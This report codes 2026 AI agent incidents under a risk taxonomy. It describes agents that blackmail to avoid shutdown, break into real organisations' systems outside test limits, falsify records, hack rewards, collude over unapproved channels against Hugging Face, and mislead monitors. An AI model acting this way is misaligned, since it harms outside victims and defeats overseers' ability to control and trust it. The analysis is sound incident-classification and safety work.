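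The main alternative is 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness, which includes missing safeguards and other design oversights. It fits better if the case is classified by its remedies. AISI plans tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent as it works, and better checks that an exercise can be solved, none of which changes the model. But 7.3 would group the case with the Replit deletion, where the public record didn't establish a deliberate cover-up. In the British test, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity, which is evidence of misaligned behaviour that the Replit case lacked.

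The drawback of choosing 7.1 is that the code no longer identifies what happened to the victim. If two engineers each receive an email threatening to publish their private messages, one sent by a colleague with a chatbot's help and the other by an agent acting without instructions, the first case is 4.3 and the second is 7.1. Both engineers need the same advice about keeping the evidence, getting help and not giving in. But a charity that filters the repository's categories for extortion will find only the first case. The second is in 7.1, among cases of systems hoarding computing power or concealing their plans, many of which have no particular victim.

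The division makes more sense for a developer, who can stop the criminal colleague by blocking their account but can stop the agent only by changing the model or its access. However, one code has to serve both readers. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't record types of harm, such as economic loss or death. The Incident Tracker has separate fields for harm, so an incident coded there could keep some of the information that the subdomain leaves out.

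### How an AI system came to have intentions

The Intent axis is meant to separate deliberate harms from accidents, based on whether the outcome was expected. This works well for a fraudster who wants money and for an engineer who forgets a safeguard. It is less clear how to apply the test when the agent expects an outcome that its user doesn't.

The history of the intent axis doesn't settle the matter. In an appendix, Slattery and colleagues explain how the MIT team first derived intent from Yampolskiy's four causes of danger. The team classified danger that someone creates on purpose as external and Intentional, and danger that someone creates by mistake as external and Unintentional. Danger from the environment got its own intent level, Environmental, for cases without an intentional actor. The team classified danger that a system brings about independently as internal and Unintentional,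 whether it arose before or after deployment.

In the same draft, the team told coders to ask whether a risk arose from the intention of "the AI system, an external actor, or something else". This allowed AI systems to have intentions, but the draft classified everything they did independently as unintended. The team was most likely thinking of the makers' intentions. Its example of an internal cause was an AI that becomes self-aware or makes itself superhuman, which its makers may never have intended. The examples for the intent levels also concern human choices. People might deliberately design a system to be biased, or accidentally make it biased by training it on incomplete data.

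The final taxonomy replaced "intentional action" with an expected outcome from pursuing a goal. This makes the axis easier to apply to software, because a program can pursue a goal and predict a result even if it has no inner life. The preprint's main text refers to the goal of an entity, and an AI system counts as one, but the short definitions in the preprint and on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website don't mention an entity. One of the main text's examples of an intentional risk is a system that people program to deceive, so the intention is again human.

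In practice, the coders treated AI systems as capable of intent, coding about half of the records in 7.1 as both AI and Intentional. Under the first draft's conversion, many of these would have been Unintentional. The axis has therefore changed considerably from its original form, and its definitions can be read in two ways.

On a functional reading, a system intends an outcome if it chooses its actions because it predicts they will lead to that outcome, whether or not it is conscious. A coder looks for signs of planning, such as steps that only make sense as means to the outcome, or a new attempt after the first one fails. On a stricter reading, only people can intend things, so an outcome is Intentional only if some person expected it while pursuing a goal. If no one did, the outcome is an accident, and the agent's plan is just part of how it happened.

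The functional and strict readings produce different codes whenever a person sets a goal and an agent chooses how to reach it. Suppose a debt collector tells an agent to recover an unpaid bill, and the agent threatens to send the debtor's medical records to her employer. The collector didn't expect the threat, but the agent, in the functional sense, expected it to produce the money. A functional reader codes the threat as AI and Intentional, and a strict reader codes it as AI and Unintentional. If the collector had told the agent to use any means necessary, the strict reader might well change the code, because the collector should then have expected something like this threat. Even that change is debatable, since the definition is about what somebody expected, not what they should have expected.

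The table applies both readings to the two cases. All the codings are this report's own. The experiment is coded as if its fictional events had happened at a company using a released model.

| Case | Reading | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail to avoid a shutdown | Functional | AI | Intentional | Post-deployment | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals |
| | Strict | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | 7.1, with 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness a closer rival |
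| Pressure on the GitHub maintainers | Functional | AI | Intentional | Other | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals |
| | Strict | AI | Unintentional | Other | 7.1, with 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness a closer rival |

Only the intent is certain to change between the two readings. The entity stays the same because the Entity axis records whose decision or action caused the risk, and on either reading that can be an AI system's. The timing in the British case is Other because AISI used finished models in a configuration that the public couldn't buy. The subdomain is less certain on the strict reading, because someone who denies that software can intend anything may also object to a category named after an AI's "own goals", and would have some reason to classify both cases as failures under 7.3.

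The strict reading keeps attention on the people who built, tested and connected the agent, and it prevents a company from presenting its product as the offender. It also avoids guesses about what happens inside a model. But it makes the intent axis much less useful, because any harm an agent causes is Unintentional if no person wanted it, and the entity will usually be Human if a person did. Under this reading, the blackmail would get the same causal codes as the deleted Replit database.

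Those two harms call for different defences. An agent that deletes data by mistake will probably not try to get around a lock that blocks the command. The agent on GitHub changed its approach several times when it met resistance, so anyone trying to stop it also had to plan for the next attempt. This report uses the functional reading because it distinguishes these cases without a theory of machine minds and matches how the team coded much of 7.1.

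It does require evidence of planning. AISI's technical report includes a summary of the model's reasoning before it posted the second review. The agent planned to wait a few minutes so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This is better evidence than the Replit agent's apology, which came after the event, because the agent made the plan first and then carried it out. The summary is not the model's complete reasoning, but the two accounts and the timing of the posts also suggest planning.

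Even so, the functional code for the British case could turn out to be wrong. AISI can't say when, or whether, the agent understood that the maintainers were real, and its analysis so far has given mixed results. If the agent took them for characters in the exercise, it intended to deceive somebody but didn't expect to deceive a real person. A coder who treats the deception as the outcome would still choose Intentional, but one who treats the harm to real people as the outcome would have to choose Unintentional, even on the functional reading. The blackmail experiment raises the same difficulty if Claude thought it was in a story. The definition doesn't specify how to describe an outcome, so in cases like these the code can depend on which description the coder chooses.

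## Models under test that broke into real organisations

The AI Security Institute connected its agents to the internet on purpose, but in Anthropic's tests the connection was a mistake. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests that the company thought were sealed off from the internet. The repository's Timing axis has no obvious place for harm that happens during a test exercise but falls on outsiders.

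### The breaches

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. In the incidents it found, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search.

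By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact. In four runs it failed to find the flag, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and broke in. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, for the fictional company to install. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that check new packages by installing them. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's database.

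The third model was an internal one "not intended for general release", according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, broke into someone else's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth breach, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work. It then got into a third party's machine. Meta and Google have made similar disclosures.

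### An explanation that changed within six weeks

Someone classifying the breaches based on the July post would probably blame the people who set up the tests. Anthropic described the events as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The only published classification among the sources here, in the machine-generated text of the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), similarly attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments.

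Anthropic soon revised its account. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described a failure of operational security, but added two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic conceded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the July post had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

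The September assessment draws on replays, in which researchers restarted a model partway through its original run, changed the evidence it saw, and counted how often it carried on. When they added stronger signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload, and even then the model sometimes looked for a simulated way to do it.

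Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The internal model ended the task in every replay in which the researchers gave it a way to do so soon after it had lost its target. But its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

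All of this comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own product, and a replay can't fully reproduce a run that lasted many hours. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate. The September account is still a better basis for coding than the July one because it draws on much more work and is less flattering to Anthropic.

This report codes the entity as AI for the three breaches disclosed in July, because the models chose to attack these systems. A coder who had only the July post could defend Human, because the set-up was faulty, or Other, because the set-up and the models' choices both contributed. The intent is Intentional on the functional reading, because each model acted in order to get into the systems. As with the GitHub maintainers, this code is less certain if the outcome is defined as harm to a *real* victim. The replays reduce that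 doubt for Mythos 5, since it continued about as often when it acknowledged that the target might be real as when it did not.

These incidents also show why a coder shouldn't take a model's stated beliefs at face value. Anthropic had one of its monitoring systems, a language model, review the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It flagged about half when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results.

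### Which models had been released

Slattery and colleagues tie deployment to use by end users, so for each breach a coder needs to know when the model was released and when the test run took place. The public record doesn't give both dates for every model.

The internal model is the easiest of the three to classify. Anthropic had not released the model when the run took place in June 2026, so this report codes the breach as Pre-deployment. The label is slightly odd even here, because it implies a later release and Anthropic had no plans for a general release.

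The earliest of the three breaches happened in April, but Anthropic hasn't published the day. It was probably the one by Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, says that Opus 4.7 became available on 16 April. Anthropic says that the exercises are part of the evaluations it regularly runs before release, so the breach is more likely to have happened in the first half of April than the second.

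The date of the Mythos 5 run is even less clear. The model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks (Anthropic, 2026), was public by 25 June, and the run could have taken place before or after that. This report codes the timing for both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as Other, the level for cases without a clear time. If Anthropic publishes the dates, the timing will more likely be coded as Pre-deployment.

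Even exact dates might not settle the matter for Mythos 5, because it isn't clear what counts as its release. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has safeguards against cyber misuse, and as Mythos 5, which lacks them and goes to partners. Those partners are end users, so their access seems to meet the preprint's definition, but most of the public can't use Mythos 5.

An earlier dispute also concerned what counts as deployment. According to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on a discussion site, giving an earlier Mythos model to a small set of outside customers might already have counted as public deployment under the company's safety policy. The policy also appeared to require a published discussion of the risks for some purely internal deployments. A one-line definition in a taxonomy will leave room for the same argument,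 since even a company's detailed policy does.

### One kind of conduct, several timing codes

The British test of Mythos 5 took place in late July, when the model was finished and partners could use it. This report coded the timing as Other, but a coder who considered only whether the model had been released would choose Post-deployment. If Anthropic's own run had taken place in May, the same coder would have to choose Pre-deployment. In both tests, the model ran without its usual safeguards and planted malicious code outside the exercise to solve it.

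"Pre-deployment" also suggests a fault in an unfinished product, such as biased training data or a coding error, that someone can correct before anybody gets hurt. The company whose user records Opus 4.7 downloaded was harmed before any such correction. It wasn't a customer and had not agreed to a test, and the harm would have been no worse if the model had already been on sale for a year.

The distinction can mislead people who rely on a model's record since release. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR agreed, and said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks "without major incidents". An early version of the model had broken into a stranger's machine in January, and nobody had noticed. METR's statement about the released model may have been correct, but a record that begins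 at release couldn't include the January breach.

A coder could assign the timing code based on when the model was released, the setting of the run, or when the victim was harmed. The last rule counts a system as deployed once it damages an outsider's computers, because for the outsider it is already in use. The table applies each rule to the four breaches and the British test. All the codes are this report's own.

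| Case | By the model's release | By the setting of the run | By when the victim was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6, January | Pre-deployment | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment |
| Opus 4.7, probably April | Pre-deployment before 16 April, Post-deployment from then on | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment |
| Mythos 5, date unpublished | Depends on the date | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment |
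| Internal model, June | Pre-deployment | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment |
| Mythos 5 in the British test, July | Post-deployment | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment, if contact with outsiders counts as harm |

Coding by release is closest to the preprint's definition and requires only two dates. But the code then depends on when the attack happened. If Opus 4.7 had attacked the company on 15 April and again on 17 April, the two attacks would get different codes even though neither the model nor the test had changed.

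Coding by setting avoids this and groups cases that share a remedy, which is to contain the test. But it misclassifies harm from an auditor's test of a model that millions of people already use. That harm would count as Pre-deployment, which the definition clearly doesn't allow.

Judging timing from the victim's point of view gives the most natural answer for these breaches. But it would code an early version still in training as Post-deployment, which the definition reserves for models that are "trained and deployed". It would also make the timing axis almost useless for incidents, because nearly all of them are already coded Post-deployment and most of the rest would move there.

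This report keeps the release rule because that rule follows the published definition. Slattery and colleagues say that several stages might work better than two. A separate testing stage would put all five cases under one code regardless of their dates, but that code wouldn't show whether anyone outside the test was affected.

### A cyberattack that nobody ordered

The organisations would have good reason to call these events cyberattacks. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026), argued that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint. Subdomain 4.2 (Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm) fits what the victims suffered: stolen credentials, copied data and unauthorised access to their systems.

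Domain 4 doesn't fit the cause, because it covers people who use AI to do harm. Anthropic told the models to attack a fictional company in an exercise, and nobody chose the real victims as targets. The precedent of autonomous weapons doesn't support using domain 4 either, because Anthropic, unlike a commander or the spies who directed Claude Code, didn't want to hit any real target.

A search by type of harm misses the breaches if they are left out of subdomain 4.2, just as it misses an agent's blackmail if that is left out of the fraud subdomain. Yet a security team would have to repair the damage from the breaches in much the same way as damage caused by the spies.

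Subdomain 7.1 (AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values) fits the breaches best among the subdomains for failures in the AI system. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the breaches, but, as in the British test, the definition is broader than the name. The definition also allows for humans to have introduced the behaviour during development, which fits what Anthropic found about Mythos 5. The company had removed some training tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. A version trained with more such tasks showed less biased reasoning in simulated tests.

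The other plausible code is 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness, since the models misjudged a situation that the prompt had prepared them for badly. It fits Opus 4.7 almost as well as 7.1 does, because that model mostly held back once it recognised that it lacked permission. It is probably the better code for the early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to quit but couldn't. This report codes the three breaches from the July disclosure as 7.1, with the most confidence for Mythos 5. It codes the January breach as 7.3, at least until METR has examined it.

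### Dangerous capabilities

A coder could assign subdomain 7.2, AI possessing dangerous capabilities, instead of choosing between 7.1 and 7.3. It covers systems that develop, gain access to or receive abilities that increase their potential to cause mass harm. Slattery and colleagues list deception, the development and acquisition of weapons, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, cyber-offense, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. The definition allows for both misaligned systems and plain failure, so the coder would not have to decide whether the models were misaligned or only mistaken.

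But that code would describe what a system can do and leave out what went wrong. The breaches also didn't require exceptional skill. The models got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords, and Anthropic found no sign that they had discovered or exploited complex flaws. The breaches affected a handful of organisations, which does not amount to mass harm.

Comparison with later models is also evidence against capability as the main explanation. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Its successor Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in Anthropic's replay comparison, did so in 33%. If capability were the main cause, the stronger model should have taken such actions more often. The simulation is only rough evidence, because the software running it was set up to provoke bad behaviour and models could correctly recognise that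 the scene was simulated.

Situational awareness, a system's grasp of what it is and where it is running, is on the list of dangerous abilities because a system that knows when people are watching can behave well only then. In these tests, however, better situational awareness would probably have prevented some of the harm. The internal model broke off its attack when it concluded that its target was real.

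Subdomain 7.2 would suit the purpose of the tests much better than their outcome, because developers run them to find out how dangerous a model's hacking skills could be. If a model found a serious unknown flaw in widely used software but never left the test environment, 7.2 would be the right code for that risk, even though no incident had occurred.

### The faulty test as a failure of governance

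None of these codes covers the open internet connection. The closest is 6.5 Governance failure, which Slattery and colleagues define by "inadequate regulatory frameworks and oversight mechanisms" that fail to keep pace with AI development. The wording seems to refer mainly to governments, but a company's checks on its own tests are also oversight mechanisms.

Anthropic's August post gives some support for this reading. The company admits that when it strengthened its security in the spring, it overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside companies. It had mostly relied on the configuration of the test environment as the only barrier. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it only used software to review a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The earliest breach disclosed in July went undetected for about three months, and the one from January for about seven.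 The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its July post hadn't noticed anything either.

The regulatory half of the definition is also relevant. In August, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, joined colleagues in calling for hearings and federal guardrails because of the breaches. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year, or whether it had reported any such incidents to a government body. Outsiders could learn about these incidents only if the company chose to look for them and publish what it found.

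A single wrong network setting is still a weak example of failed governance. If it qualified by itself, so would nearly every technical fault that a manager could have caught. A coder could instead classify it under 7.3 as a design oversight, like Replit's failure to separate its databases, although Replit's fault was in the product it sold and this one was in the environment meant to contain the model under test. The months without detection fit 6.5 better than the setting does, because oversight is meant to catch such mistakes.

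If a framework described the danger as "developers test powerful agents in environments that nobody checks", this report would code it as Human, Unintentional, Pre-deployment and 6.5. The timing code is straightforward because the fault lies in how developers work before release. Anthropic's remedies also fit this coding. It now asks outside evaluators to check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the exercise can be solved, and monitor each run as it happens. Prompts should also set limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may be false.

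## A group of agents that attacked Hugging Face

The Anthropic models that broke into outside systems each worked alone, but about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. These agents had found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. The attack is therefore a good test for subdomain 7.6, Multi-agent risks, which covers harm from interaction between agents.

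### The attack

Two reports on the attack appeared on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report*. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

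The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to use a specific weakness to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

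The test's makers had unintentionally included many impossible tasks. They estimate the share at 30 to 40%, while OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that the agents shared, and others replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

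Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without breaking into anything. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any that had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never ran this check, so the agents could have submitted the text and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. One agent with an unusually large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

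This search led agents to attack Hugging Face, because they hoped private data on the platform would show how the scorer worked. After one agent obtained internal data on 11 July, hundreds of others abandoned their projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day.

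Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the break-in to one of its models on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems.

### Where the two reports differ

The two reports largely agree about what the agents did but disagree about why. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. They used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

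The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and most of the agents had expressed both motives. Still, many agents were already confident that their task had no solution, so a search for answers explains their behaviour poorly. The disagreement about motive hardly affects the coding, because either way the agents were trying to pass a test dishonestly.

A second difference concerns the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified the record of some of its actions, apparently in small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Anyone coding the agents' intent depends on the transcripts, so even small falsifications are a reason for caution. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely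 on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the reading. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The reports also cover different periods. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account for the earlier history. OpenAI says that agents in training were already leaving each other notes in May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. The agents' activity then caused an outage, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July before the leaders responsible for incidents understood the messages' significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several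 warnings.

### What subdomain 7.6 covers

The Domain Taxonomy had 23 subdomains until 2025, when the MIT team added subdomain 7.6 along with a report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues (2025). The team coded that report only under 7.6. In the preprint's table of documents, the report has a mark under 7.6 but a total of zero subdomains, probably because nobody updated the total after adding the new column.

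Slattery and colleagues draw heavily on Hammond's report to describe subdomain 7.6. They distinguish three kinds of failure by what the agents are trying to achieve and how people expect them to behave.

The first is miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but fail to cooperate effectively, for instance because they choose incompatible strategies. In an example from Hammond's report, driving models were trained on either American or Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles. When put together, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although all of them were trying to clear a path. Each model might have driven well among others trained on the same conventions.

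In conflict, agents have different but overlapping goals and compete in harmful ways. They might fight over a shared resource or escalate military tensions, and they could make coercion and extortion easier. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as agents jointly evading safeguards or manipulating a market. Agents may develop hidden communication channels without being explicitly trained to. Slattery and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid messages in ordinary text that equally capable monitoring models failed to detect.

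The description also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely. The table matches each with something that happened in July. The matches are this report's own, and some are less exact than others.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Possible example in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Readers could not tell who had written a message, and one agent accidentally impersonated another |
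| Network effects | Small changes spread through connected systems | After one agent's discovery, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board |
| Selection pressures | Problematic behaviour gets rewarded | OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels |
| Destabilising dynamics | Feedback loops and unpredictable behaviour | Each advance into Hugging Face drew in more agents, which then made further advances |
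| Commitment problems | Agents can't trust one another's promises | An agent promised to risk its own task for an experiment, then tried to delay, and another pressed it to keep its word |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that its members lack | The group reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent probably could not have reached |
| Multi-agent security vulnerabilities | Connections between agents create new weaknesses | Login details found by one agent became available to all |

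Slattery and colleagues' warning that agents may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous" fits this case less well, because these agents were not clearly safe on their own. In May, a single agent in training had used a Hugging Face user's login credential, which was exposed online, to search for a missing file it needed.

### Entity, intent and timing

This report codes the attack as AI, Intentional and Other.

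The entity is AI because no person told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A coder could reasonably choose Human instead, since OpenAI had switched off safeguards, set impossible tasks and resumed testing after a warning. In OpenAI's later experiments, running a model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A coder who gave equal weight to the company's and the agents' choices could use Other.

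On the functional reading, this is a clearer case of intent than the Anthropic breaches, in which some models mistook a real victim for part of the exercise. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent noted in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server". Another identified the attack as malicious and did not take part. A third decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using the stolen access.

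The timing is Other because, under the release rule, the internal model is Pre-deployment and GPT-5.6 Sol is Post-deployment. A coder who based the timing on the model that did most of the work would choose Pre-deployment.

### Whether copies can collude

Collusion usually means that parties with separate interests cooperate in secret, as when two shops agree on prices. Most of the agents were copies of one model working on similar tasks, and some had the same task. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very cryptic messages at once, possibly because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models. One could argue that the 700 agents were one system running 700 times, and that a system can't collude with itself. The case would then belong in 7.1, with other misbehaviour by a single system.

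But the agents had partly separate interests, because each had its own task, budget and score. In a few cases, they traded favours. Some also ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated because ending its run early would "forfeit our chance", and others urged it to go ahead.

The definition in 7.6 requires only cooperation that people do not want, not separate interests, so this report accepts the term "collusion" even for agents that are copies of each other. OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through an official tool, and the same notes sent through that tool could have been ordinary teamwork. They count as collusion here because OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation.

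The agents also miscoordinated. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another found that something had overwritten its work despite its request to wait. The subdomain lists miscoordination as a danger, but here it probably slowed the attackers down, which would have helped Hugging Face.

### Four subdomains for one attack

Subdomain 4.2 (Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm) best describes Hugging Face's loss, because the company suffered a cyberattack. Before OpenAI came forward, 4.2 would also have been a sensible code for the whole event. Hugging Face had reported an intrusion by an unknown party's agent to law enforcement, and a coder could reasonably have assumed that a criminal was directing the agent. Five days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on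 OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The code for the event would then have had to change, although the damage was the same. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately, and 4.2 would be the right code for those attacks.

The case for subdomain 7.2, AI possessing dangerous capabilities, is that the agents discovered unknown software weaknesses and combined them to attack a company's live systems. OpenAI's lessons for security teams are mostly about these capabilities. But 7.2 does not explain why the agents used their skills against an outsider, and the harm was well short of mass harm. Classifying the Anthropic breaches under 7.2 has the same drawbacks.

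Subdomain 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, explains more of the attack. Its definition includes reward hacking, which OpenAI also identified as the cause. In a blog post about the investigation, OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and earned a reward.

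Reward hacking doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because an agent that was only maximising its own score would not have ended its run to help unfamiliar agents with theirs. OpenAI's explanation is that training with the official tool had taught the models that collaboration was useful, and they kept collaborating through unapproved channels. This explanation concerns interaction between agents, so it supports classifying the incident under 7.6.

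| Subdomain | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | The break-in that Hugging Face suffered | That no person ordered it |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | The agents' willingness to cheat and to ignore limits | That they pooled their discoveries and divided the work |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | The skill that made the attack possible | Why the agents used it against an outsider |
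| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | The unauthorised cooperation | What happened to the victim, and how ready each agent was to misbehave |

The rule is to choose the single most relevant subdomain, and one way to do that is to imagine the case without each cause. Without a message board, a few agents might still have broken into something, as Anthropic's models did, but hundreds could not have built on one another's discoveries within hours. If the agents had had a message board but been unwilling to cheat, they might have exchanged honest solutions. Much of the early discussion was about solving the tasks, which would not have harmed Hugging Face. The attack needed both causes, and the rule provides no way to rank them.

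This report classifies the attack under 7.6 because cooperation turned a common tendency to cheat into an attack on this scale. An engineer designing a system in which many agents share tools would also learn more from cases in that category. The case for 7.1 is nearly as strong, since a developer deciding what to change in a model's training would learn more from the cases there. The hundredfold reduction in OpenAI's experiments also came from changing the conditions under which a model ran, not from isolating agents from one another.

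### Agents that act alone

Subdomain 7.6 is the only one that concerns agents by definition, but it covers harms from interaction between agents. An agent that deletes a database or blackmails an engineer by itself does not meet the definition, however autonomous it is. Of the cases this report has coded, only the Hugging Face attack falls under 7.6. The others fall under 2.2, 4.2, 7.1 and 7.3. Of these, the British test comes closest to meeting the definition of 7.6, because one agent left messages that later agents used, but a single agent carried out most of the actions against outsiders.

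The size of this gap is unknown. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents worked against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results. Counting how many of these involved a single agent would be a useful first step toward estimating the gap.

Counting the agents would not always be easy, because one product can contain several and the company using it may not know how many. Suppose one agent misreads an instruction and deletes a company's database. At another company, a planning agent passes an instruction to a helper agent, which misreads it and deletes the database. By this report's reading, the first case is 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness, and the second could be 7.6, as miscoordination, although both companies suffer the same loss.

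A defender of the current taxonomy could reply that harm from a single agent does not need its own category, because the entity axis already shows that an AI system caused it and the domain should record only the kind of harm. A researcher interested in fraud by agents would filter for subdomain 4.3 (Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation) and for AI as the entity. A new subdomain would only duplicate the entity filter.

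The categories don't support that arrangement. The AI level doesn't separate agents from chatbots, and it misses agents that people direct or hijack, such as those in the espionage campaign and EchoLeak, which this report coded as Human. Subdomain 4.3 can rarely be combined with the AI level because it was written for harms with a human culprit, as the blackmail case showed. The entity axis also gives one agent the same code as 700 agents.

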